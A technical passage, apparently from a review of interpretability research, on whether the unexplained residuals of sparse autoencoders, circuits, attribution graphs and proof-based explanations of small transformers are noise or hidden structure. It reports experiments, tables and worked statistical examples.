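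The author's reply also mentioned very preliminary evidence from other small networks, particularly ones trained on modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. A proof has to cover the worst case for the residual, so the accuracy it guarantees drops steeply as the hypothesis explains less. If most of these residuals were noise, accuracy with random replacements should stay high even where the proofs fail. But it dropped similarly steeply, and the author concluded that there seems to be only a narrow range of hypotheses whose residual is structureless but can't be proved to be.

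This finding would be important if it held more widely, because most residuals that defeat a proof would then contain something the hypothesis missed. But the author gave no figures, and the evidence came from toy networks.

### Do sparse autoencoders make errors worse than noise?

A 2024 dispute about SAEs depended on the choice of null model. An online post that March described tests on GPT-2 small. The researcher replaced residual stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, which deletes the SAE's errors, and separately moved the activations the same distance in random directions. The post compared how much each change affected the model's predictions using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities agree and grows as they differ.

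The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The researcher also compared the reconstructions for individual words with 500 random moves each. Many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as a typical random move did, but others changed them far more. The post called the errors "pathological" and suggested that SAEs were missing important parts of what the network represents.

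In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison and confirmed that the errors do more damage than moves in random directions. But they considered random directions an unfair baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

An earlier attempt to fix this had moved each activation towards another one, either real or artificial. This has a flaw of its own. Moving from $x$ towards $y$ means adding a multiple of $y - x$, so it also subtracts part of the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this does extra damage. They therefore used two baselines that leave $x$ out:

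- **Covariance-matched:** Draw two artificial activations from a bell curve with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and move $x$ in the direction of their difference.
- **Real:** Do the same with two real activations from other places in the data.

Lee and Heimersheim tested these baselines on about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words). The damage from the SAE errors was generally closer to the damage from both baselines than to that from the random directions. At layer 6, it nearly matched the damage from the covariance-matched baseline. They concluded that the errors were no longer pathologically large, but the match varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why.

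This undermines the original argument that SAE errors must be special because they are so damaging, but it doesn't show that the errors are noise. Both new baselines copy how activations vary rather than how the errors vary. The real baseline isn't meant to be structureless. If activations are sums of features, as Lee and Heimersheim assume when they justify this baseline, then the difference between two activations is also a sum of features. An SAE error that does as much damage as such a difference could therefore consist of features that the SAE missed.

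This test also may not have been able to detect structure. At layer 6, the real and covariance-matched baselines had almost the same average effect on the predictions, although one uses actual activations and the other uses random numbers. A measure that barely separates these two provides little evidence about which of them an SAE error resembles. Lee and Heimersheim warn that an average may oversimplify how the network responds.

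They also tested "end-to-end" SAEs, trained to preserve the network's predictions. Moving activations in the direction of these SAEs' errors had little effect up to a distance of about 50, beyond which the damage rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations are about 82 apart on average. These errors aren't typical of random noise either, because they have so little effect for their size. Training has pushed them into directions that the network mostly ignores.

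Other experiments had mixed results. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards real targets and towards the targets' SAE reconstructions. The network responded almost identically in both cases, but the sharp change in its predictions came slightly later on the way to a reconstruction. The paper interprets this small, systematic delay as a sign of lost information. Engels and colleagues found clearer evidence of structure without using noise, by showing that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation.

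*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used null models to test the SAEs themselves, comparing fully trained SAEs with ones in which part of the dictionary stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions preserved the network's predictions only modestly less well. A version that could adjust its random directions slightly did about as well as some fully trained SAEs, and sometimes better. A small error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's real features, and the residual may reflect the SAE more than the network.

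### Comparing circuits with random circuits

Researchers can also use chance as a yardstick for circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed statistical tests for this purpose. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be unlikely under it. Three of the tests set a strict standard:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. The test allows the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
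- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, after researchers knock out the circuit, the scores of the remaining network are statistically unrelated to those of the full network. The test shuffles the pairing between the two lists of scores and checks whether the real pairing shows a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones.
- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis is that removing a given connection from the circuit has a larger effect than removing most useless connections would. Since nobody knows which connections are useless, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and assume that those are.

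The independence test is most directly relevant to the residual, which here is everything outside the circuit. If the residual's scores still rise and fall with the full network's, the residual contains information about the task that the circuit was supposed to contain.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from programs that researchers had compiled into a network's weights, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from earlier interpretability research.

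| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated phrase (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing software documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that passed some of the tests came from toy networks, and the two that failed every test came from GPT-2. For both GPT-2 circuits, the test detected information about the task outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the connections from the GPT-2 circuit for names and about half from the one for years while keeping roughly the same faithfulness.

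A pass is harder to interpret because, in the equivalence and independence tests, the null hypothesis is what the researchers hope is true. A circuit therefore passes whenever the test doesn't detect a problem. Suppose a circuit outscores the network on 70% of inputs, when the allowed range is 40% to 60%. With only 20 inputs, a simple version of the test would need at least 17 wins to reject equivalence at the 5% level, so the circuit would pass about 89% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss real differences.

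The equivalence test also does not measure the size of the differences, so a circuit would pass if it scored slightly better than the network on half of all inputs and far worse on the other half.

Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random circuits. A circuit passes the first if it imitates the network better than 90% of random circuits, and the second if knocking it out does more damage than knocking out a random circuit. The GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the network's connections, which is strong evidence that the researchers who found them had identified something important. But a random circuit can fail because it lacks one crucial connection, so outperforming it doesn't show that everything outside the GPT-2 circuits is noise.

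Strangely, for the two GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire network did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with ones from a similar but altered sentence, but not when they set the activations to zero. They concluded that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

### Could researchers turn the residual into noise?

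Researchers who can't show that a network's residual is noise might instead change the network until it is. They could replace the residual with random noise and keep the resulting network, retrain a network to fit its explanation, add noise throughout training, or train a network with fewer weights to explain. In each case, the findings apply to the altered network, so they are useful only if people use that network instead of the original.

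The reader in the 2024 discussion pointed out that even if nobody can prove the original network safe, researchers can build one in which the noise hypothesis is true by drawing random values once, replacing the residual with them, and keeping the result. Training can't have stored a mechanism in those values, because they come from a random number generator.

If the noise copies the covariance of the old residual, it also copies any structure in that covariance. Further training would invalidate the guarantee, because it could make use of the random values. Random weights can still cause mistakes on particular inputs.

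**Fitting the network to its explanation.** Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted an SAE into a language model so that later layers received only the SAE's reconstruction. They froze the SAE and the original weights, and trained small added weight matrices to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's. The altered model has no residual at the SAE's layer, because everything that passes through is a sum of the SAE's features.

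Inserting an SAE normally makes a model's predictions worse. In Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion weights, adapters (added weights) removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss and left between 0.01 and 0.17 nats of it. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adapters reduced the model's loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. The adapters were still improving when training stopped, so the remaining loss doesn't reliably measure how much useful information the SAE had discarded.

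The adapters' new weights also need explaining. Chen and colleagues trained them to imitate the original model, so they may have learned to predict what the missing part of an activation would have contributed, using the SAE's features or other words in the text. A mechanism that used to depend on the residual could therefore continue in a different form inside the adapters.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) also tried small adapters after the SAE and compared them with fine-tuning the SAE itself. The adapters gave roughly 60% of the improvement, but adding them after the fine-tuning brought little further gain, so both methods seem to repair mostly the same damage.

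**Adding noise during training.** The reader also suggested adding random noise to every neuron, or to the residual stream between layers, during both training and use. A penalty on large activations would stop the network from making them so large that the noise had little effect. Real mechanisms would then have to use signals stronger than the noise, and anything unexplained below the noise level would have to be structureless, because the noise would destroy any structure there.

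This is wrong if "below that level" refers to one coordinate at a time. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of 4,096 coordinates, and a hidden signal shifts every coordinate by only $0.1\sigma$. The length of the whole signal is

$$\sqrt{4096 \times (0.1\sigma)^2} = 64 \times 0.1\sigma = 6.4\sigma.$$

Independent noise has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$ along any single direction, including the direction of the signal. Guessing from one coordinate whether the signal is present gives an accuracy of about 52%, but a later neuron that combines all 4,096 coordinates with the right weights would be wrong only about once in 1,500 cases. Training with noise might encourage such signals, because spreading information over many coordinates protects it from the noise.

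The idea works better if researchers compare the noise with the residual's total length. If that length is at most $0.1\sigma$, even the best possible detector will be right only about 52% of the time, so no later computation that uses only this noisy activation can depend much on the residual. This condition is strict because, with 4,096 coordinates, the typical shift in each one can be no more than about $0.0016\sigma$.

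The condition also has to cover every position a later layer can read from. A language model that reads 4,096 words can combine a signal of length $0.1\sigma$ at each word into a total of $6.4\sigma$, even if the noise differs for every word. Noise injection can therefore support a guarantee that a residual is harmless, but only if the residual is tiny across the whole text.

Another approach is to train the network so that there is less to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero. A weight of zero does nothing, so it leaves no residual. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with a similar loss. Ablating the circuits while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance. The researchers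 could also make the circuits as accurate as they wanted by including more connections, which made the residual smaller but the explanation longer.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined the surviving weights one by one. A substantial fraction seemed to have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. However, other nonzero weights remain unexplained, and the same weight can play different roles in different circuits.

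The sparse models are new networks, so their circuits don't automatically explain the dense models that people already use. The 2025 paper connects the two by training sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. The bridges are trained so that mixtures of sparse and dense layers still predict text well. Even if these mixtures predict well on average, the sparse and dense models can differ on individual inputs, and whatever the dense model does differently is a new residual.

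## Can the residual be predicted from the model's activations?

Replacing a residual with noise shows whether the network's performance depends on the residual's structure. Researchers can also look for structure directly, by trying to predict the residual. They record the network's activations and the residual on many inputs, fit a simple formula from one to the other, and score the formula on inputs they did not use for fitting. The usual score is

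$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared prediction error}}{\text{variance of the residual}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect formula and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

Testing on new inputs matters because a formula with many adjustable numbers will slightly fit any data, even pure noise. If a formula with 5,000 adjustable numbers is fitted to 150,000 examples of noise, it will seem to explain about 3% of the variance (5,000/150,000) in those examples, but it will explain none in new ones.

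The formula must also be simple, since a predictor that could recompute the residual would succeed every time. If a simple formula succeeds, the residual has structure, in that a short rule links it to the activations. Failure shows only that no formula of that kind works.

### What a linear formula misses

The earlier example of French sentences and questions shows the problem. Let $a$ be +1 for French sentences and −1 for others, let $b$ be +1 for questions and −1 for other sentences, and let the residual be $r = ab$. A linear formula can only add up multiples of $a$ and $b$, and neither is correlated with $r$:

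$$E[r \cdot a] = E[a^2 b] = E[b] = 0, \qquad E[r \cdot b] = E[a b^2] = E[a] = 0.$$

The best linear formula therefore predicts zero for every sentence and has an $R^2$ of 0, however much data the researchers collect. A quadratic formula can include the product $ab$, so its $R^2$ is 1.

The same thing happens with longer products. The parity of $k$ independent ±1 features is $r = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k$, which is +1 when an even number of them are −1. A formula whose terms each multiply fewer than $k$ features has an $R^2$ of 0, because every term leaves out at least one feature of the parity. That feature is equally often +1 and −1 whatever the others are, so each term's correlation with the parity is zero.

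A researcher who doesn't know which features matter has to search for the right product, and with 1,000 features and $k = 5$ there are about 8 trillion candidates. To compute the parity, the network only has to count how many of five features are −1, so a mechanism can be easy to run but very hard to find. But if the network has already computed the parity and stored it along a separate direction, fitting a linear formula will recover it immediately.

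Statisticians have a similar problem when they check an ordinary regression. A line fitted by least squares always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the input variable on the data used to fit it, so they look for other patterns. If $y = x^2$ and $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat, but a plot of the residuals shows a U shape. A plot that fans out shows that the size of the errors is predictable even if their sign isn't. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) aren't least-squares fits of a linear formula, so even a linear function of the input can predict part of their error.

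### The errors of sparse autoencoders

An SAE first turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, then adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{Sae}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list is much longer than the activation, but the function $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. One common design keeps only the $k$ largest entries, and another keeps those above a learned threshold. An SAE's width is its number of features, and its sparsity is usually reported as the average number active at once. The reconstruction can be wrong because the dictionary lacks a feature, because the SAE estimates a feature's strength incorrectly, or because part of the activation isn't a sum of a few features.

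Engels and colleagues tried to predict these errors for publicly available SAEs on two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text, fitted their formulas to 150,000 of them, and tested the formulas on the rest. A linear formula predicted the error vector with an $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE, which they summarise as about half. Errors were less predictable for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active features.

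The "about half" figure is an average of $R^2$ over the coordinates of the error vector, not the share of the total variance explained. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the two can differ. Suppose one coordinate of the error has a variance of 99 and an $R^2$ of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.9. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the formula explains only 10.8% of the total variance.

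The formula found more than a trivial effect of the reconstructions' length. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% too short, so part of each error is a small copy of the activation. If the formula had found only this copy, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation and their cosine similarity would be 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear formula predicted its squared length with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. Engels and colleagues argue that missing features would produce this result. If the error is a sum of perpendicular features with lengths 1, 2 and 3, each adds 1, 4 or 9 to the squared length when it is present, and a linear formula can add these up. However, the length could also be predictable because some contexts are harder to reconstruct than others, just as noise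 in a regression can be larger for some inputs. Consistent with this, larger and smaller SAEs reconstruct the same words poorly.

### Splitting the error into parts

Engels and colleagues define the nonlinear error as whatever the linear formula fails to predict. They then compared SAEs of different widths with about 60 active features each, on layer 20 of the larger Gemma model. As Shi, Li and colleagues report, the share of the activations' variance that these SAEs left unexplained followed the curve

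$$0.186 + 2.708 \times \text{width}^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 features, 25% for 131,072, and 18.6% for an unlimited number. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond any SAE that the researchers tested. They divided the error into three parts:

| Part of the error | How they estimated it | As the SAE gets wider |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | What more width would remove | Shrinks |
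| Linear error | What the linear formula predicts even at unlimited width | Stays |
| Nonlinear error | What the linear formula cannot predict | Stays about the same |

For the SAE with 16,384 features, the linear formula predicted about half of the error, leaving a nonlinear error of roughly 16% of the activations' variance. The nonlinear error also fell somewhat in some other layers as the SAEs got wider.

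The nonlinear error seems to differ from the rest of the error. Its length was harder to predict from the activations. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the SAE left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part, compared with 54% for the predictable part. The features learned from the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. But deleting the nonlinear error still increased the model's loss about as much as expected from its size.

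They suspect that the SAE creates most of the nonlinear error by getting the strengths and directions of its features slightly wrong. To test this, they built artificial activations out of known SAE features and added Gaussian noise. Noise added to the SAE's output showed up as nonlinear error, while noise added to the activations showed up mostly in the linearly predictable part of the error.

A high $R^2$ is not enough to show that a mechanism remains undiscovered, because a linear formula can also predict noise that is already in the activation. If one coordinate of an activation were a coin toss and the SAE ignored that coordinate, the error would be the coin toss, and a linear formula could copy it with an $R^2$ of 1. The structure that a high $R^2$ proves may therefore be only the rule "copy this coordinate". Researchers can use the formula to locate the missing information, but they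 still have to find out whether it means anything.

A stricter test would be to predict the error from something that doesn't already contain it. Engels and colleagues tried this with the SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the network, and could predict only 6% to 10% of the error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. They could predict 50% of the nonlinear error from the SAE's own reconstruction, but they warn that this may be misleading because they subtract that reconstruction to calculate the nonlinear error.

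They also tried to shrink the nonlinear error by replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If the encoder's mistakes were the main source of that error, a better search should have reduced it more. The error could still come from the directions in the dictionary.

Training SAEs on a narrower subject had a larger effect. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs, and a linear formula predicted less of their remaining error. This suggests that much of the predictable error in general-purpose SAEs comes from features they lacked the capacity to learn.

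O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. However, their measure of nonlinear error, which is a share of the activation's variance and not of the error, was higher for the medical SAEs. Taken at face value, these results mean that the medical SAEs removed a lot of linear error but left slightly more error that a linear formula can't predict.

### What could the remainder be?

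**Dense components.** An SAE can only use a few features at a time to describe an activation. Suppose part of an activation is spread evenly over $k$ directions and the SAE may use only $K$ features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the SAE recovers at most about $K \log k / k$ of that part. With 60 features and 4,000 directions, the limit is about 12%, and the rest would end up in the error even if the SAE worked perfectly.

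This dense part could be noise. Shi, Li and colleagues describe an experiment comparing SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with SAEs trained on GPT-2's activations. The rates they report imply that using ten times as many features would reduce the width-dependent part of the error by about 9% for noise and 45% for GPT-2. A noise-like component would therefore explain why the error seems to level off as SAEs get wider. But a fitted curve that levels off doesn't prove that such a component exists.

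Dense components can also be very important to the network. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues gave an SAE for a Gemma model a side channel that could carry 24 directions with no sparsity limit. Removing what this channel had learned multiplied the model's loss by 7.5, and the accuracy of a classifier that identified the topic of exam questions fell from 98.7% to chance. But their component fits into 24 directions, while the dense part in Engels and colleagues' model doesn't fit into any small number. So the experiment shows that a dense component isn't necessarily noise, but it doesn't identify what ordinary SAEs leave out.

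Networks seem to represent some quantities along curves. Shi, Li and colleagues mention circles for the days of the week and a curved representation that a model uses to count characters. An SAE has to approximate a curve with straight directions.

Suppose a network stores the time as a point on a clock face, and an SAE has one feature for each of the 12 hours but can use only one at a time. Its reconstruction is exact on the hour, and at half past its error is 26% of the clock's radius. The error reverses direction at each half hour, so a linear formula predicts only about 2% of its variance. Engels and colleagues would classify nearly all of it as nonlinear error, although it can be calculated exactly from the time.

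With 24 features, the largest error would fall to 13%, so curvature alone doesn't explain an error that never goes away. It could still explain part of the error in SAEs of a realistic size.

**Computation across layers.** A network can also build up a feature over several layers, and an SAE applied to only one layer will describe only part of it. Shi, Li and colleagues note that this makes the feature harder to interpret but doesn't necessarily cause a reconstruction error, since the SAE could still reproduce the activations at its own layer. To explain a whole computation, researchers have to connect the layers, and errors at one layer then pass to the next.

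### Error nodes in circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate a language model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer that transform the residual stream. The transcoder uses sparse features, each of which can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. When the researchers replaced an 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next word stayed the same on only 50% of the test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

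To study a particular prompt, researchers measure the transcoder's error at every layer and word and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because the errors differ from prompt to prompt.

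The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt's words influence the features, how the features influence each other, and how both influence the output. Each error appears as an "error node", which has arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph shows what the error does but not what caused it. If a mechanism operates inside the errors, its effects will seem to have no cause.

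Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them, the replacement score is the fraction of the influence from the prompt to the output that flows through features. The completeness score is the fraction of the arrows into the graph's nodes that come from features, weighted by their influence on the output. Shi, Li and colleagues give both scores for the 18-layer model, together with those for ordinary transcoders that handle one layer each:

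| | One transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average number of steps in a path | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |

So 39% of the influence in the better version still passes through error nodes. Almost all of the improvement in replacement score, from 0.37 to 0.61, could come from shorter paths, which have fewer chances to run into an error. If a path avoids errors at each step with a probability equal to the completeness score, it avoids them altogether with a probability of $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ in the worse version and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ in the better one. These rough estimates are close to the actual replacement scores.

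More recent software gets higher scores on smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. A replacement score of 0.8 means that about 20% of the influence passes through errors. The models and settings differ, so the figures don't show how much the method has improved.

Researchers then simplify the graphs to make them readable, and this adds a second residual. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* considers only the 7,500 most influential features and keeps enough nodes to cover 80% of the influence.

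*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Deleting the error nodes in the residual stream completely destroyed the circuit's performance. The errors may contain information that the circuit needs, or deleting them may produce activations so unusual that later layers can't process them properly. In the post's discussion, one of the researchers replied that patching the error nodes alone made the alternative verb form more likely. This is hard to explain unless the errors carry some information about the sentence.

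### Unexplained shares of different things

People often refer to all these residuals as "dark matter" and quote a percentage. Shi, Li and colleagues warn that the published percentages measure different quantities:

| Model | What researchers measured | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance of the activations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variance of the activations, extrapolated to unlimited width | 18.6% |
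| 18-layer model | Influence on the output that passes through error nodes | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts without a satisfying explanation, in the researchers' own judgement | About 75% |

No formula converts one of these into another. Shi, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split the activation patterns for various concepts into a small interpretable part, with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. The researchers then swapped one part at a time between two concepts. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, so variance was a poor guide to which part mattered for that task.

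*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the usual training objective for SAEs doesn't measure whether a particular piece of information can still be predicted from the reconstruction. An SAE's error could therefore account for little of the variance in the activations and still contain the one fact a user wants to monitor.

### Does predictable error imply structure in the rest?

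The predictable share of an SAE's error mainly reflects the quality of the dictionary. When Engels and colleagues removed features from an SAE in their artificial experiment, the linearly predictable error grew while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. Because making the dictionary worse can raise the predictable share, finding that half of the error is predictable is not evidence that the other half has structure.

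When a formula explains half of the variance, the other half can still be perfectly structured. Suppose a network stores two rare features in a single number, which is positive when one is present and negative when the other is. Shi, Li and colleagues use this case to show that a linear formula can explain at most half of the variance of either feature. A formula that replaces negative numbers with zero recovers the positive feature almost perfectly, and it does better the rarer the features are. In other cases, the unexplained half may look random to every computationally feasible test, as a scrambled digit of the input would.

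To find out what the remainder contains, researchers have to study the remainder itself. The new SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on it explained 41% of its variance, possibly because it contains features. An SAE can also explain some of the variance of pure noise, so the figure would be more informative alongside the result for noise with the same covariance. Even if the remainder clearly differed from noise, the difference might come only from regularities that the original SAE introduced, like the errors between the hours on the clock face. To show that the network has a mechanism in the remainder, researchers would also have to find a part of the network that uses it.

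## Can a proof bound what the residual could do?

Researchers can sometimes prove that a residual doesn't matter without knowing what it contains. Gross and colleagues attempted this for their networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Each proof guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least $b$ across all 16.8 million possible inputs, most of which the network never saw in training.

### A proof as the worst possible ablation

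Write $h$ for the part of the network that the hypothesis reproduces and $r$ for the residual. The argument is

$$\text{accuracy}(h + r) \;\ge\; \min_{r' \in R}\, \text{accuracy}(h + r') \;\ge\; b,$$

where $R$ is a set of possible residuals that certainly contains the real one, such as all tables whose entries stay below some limit. If the network performs well even with the worst member of $R$, it must perform well with the real residual. This is pessimal ablation. To keep the calculation short, a proof usually picks the worst value separately for different inputs and different parts of the network, which can push $b$ well below what any single replacement would give.

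Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The record of the program's run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A mistaken hypothesis can only weaken the guarantee, whereas causal scrubbing can give a false hypothesis a score of 100%.

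A proof can establish a high lower bound on a network's accuracy without any understanding of the network. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but doesn't explain how it works. At the other extreme, anyone can prove that the accuracy is at least zero without looking at the weights. A proof is evidence for a hypothesis about how the network works only if it is much shorter than checking every input and guarantees an accuracy much higher than zero.

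### From 140 trillion operations to two million

The networks are very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each has one layer with a single attention head, and activations with 32 coordinates. The last number in the list can affect the answer in three ways: it influences which numbers the head attends to, the head may copy it, and it contributes to the output along a "direct path" that bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues trained each network on 384,000 random lists, about 2.3% of all possible lists.

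They wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives the average guarantee for some of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, cheaper attention bound | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 | $2^{12}$ |
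| Sub-cubic, cheapest ("quadratic") attention bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 | $2^{12}$ |

The brute-force proof checks every list, which takes about 140 trillion operations. The cubic proof takes about 34 million because it only checks lists with at most three different numbers. For the list (60, 12, 35, 20), the attention head takes a weighted average over the positions, and Gross and colleagues prove that mixing 12 and 35 is no worse than the worst way of using just one of them. If the network is right on (60, 12, 12, 20), (60, 35, 35, 20) and the other simplified lists with the same largest and last numbers, it must be right on the original. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

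The sub-cubic proofs go further by grouping all numbers well below the largest and using the worst member of the group. This relies on the hypothesis that the network attends much more to larger numbers. The method doesn't work when the two largest numbers are close together, so the proofs count the network as wrong on those lists. For the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, those are about 6.9% of all lists.

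The sub-cubic proofs also find the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part adds $y$ to a score and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −10, gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness by moving the average effect of $y$ from one part to the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the average guarantee of the sub-cubic proof falls from 0.702 to 0.349 for the same networks and hypothesis.

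The method scales to longer lists. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, $2^{70}$ times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%. The guarantee from the quadratic attention bound is about the same for 20 numbers (0.322) as for four (0.316), so its weakness doesn't come from the number of inputs.

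### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table shows what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality. It counts the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure claimed in the proof is correct. For example, a function that assigns two outputs to each of 64 inputs has 2 × 64 = 128 unexplained dimensions if nobody knows anything about how it works.

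For brute force, the whole network is such a function. It assigns 64 scores, one for each possible answer, to each of $64^4$ lists, which gives $64 \times 64^4 = 2^{30}$ dimensions. The cubic proof needs only five tables that describe the attention head and the direct path. These tables have 12,800 entries in total, or about $2^{14}$, based on the dimensions given in the paper. A hypothesis that one of the tables has a simple form reduces the count further.

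Despite its name, unexplained dimensionality doesn't measure the residual. A brute-force proof leaves no residual but has the most unexplained dimensions. If a hypothesis treats a nearly rank-one table as exactly rank-one, the dimension count excludes the difference. That difference reduces the guaranteed accuracy instead, so the count and the accuracy are useful only together.

Shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions, as one would expect if understanding a network lets a proof skip work. But they also tended to give weaker guarantees, because simplifying a network usually discards something. When Gross and colleagues applied the same type of proof to different networks, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the hypothesis more closely. In the clearest case, the attention table's closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

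### Why small residuals defeat proofs

The attention table should be easy to handle because it is so nearly rank-one. A program could multiply the four smaller tables that produce it and check every entry of the result. This is a small version of brute force, though, and it takes a lot of computation as networks grow. Gross and colleagues wanted to bound the residual from the four smaller tables without multiplying them in full.

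The proof splits each of the two outer factors into two rank-one pieces and a remainder, and each of the two inner factors into one rank-one piece and a remainder. Multiplying everything out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. In 35 of them, at least one factor is rank-one, so calculating them exactly takes little compute. The last is the product of the four remainders, which is the residual the proof has to bound.

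For one network, Gross and colleagues compared several bounds on the largest difference between two entries in the same row. The last column shows each figure divided by 7, which is roughly how much the attention score rises from one number to the next. The result is how many of these steps the difference could cancel.

| How the bound is calculated | Largest difference | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value, after multiplying all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
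| Row differences, after multiplying some of them | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four remainders, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, without multiplying any of them | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes of the four remainders, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

The overall size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Using only these sizes gives a bound almost 1,500 times the true value. The numbers in the lists run from 0 to 63, so a bound equivalent to 390 steps cannot rule out that the residual overturns every preference the network has.

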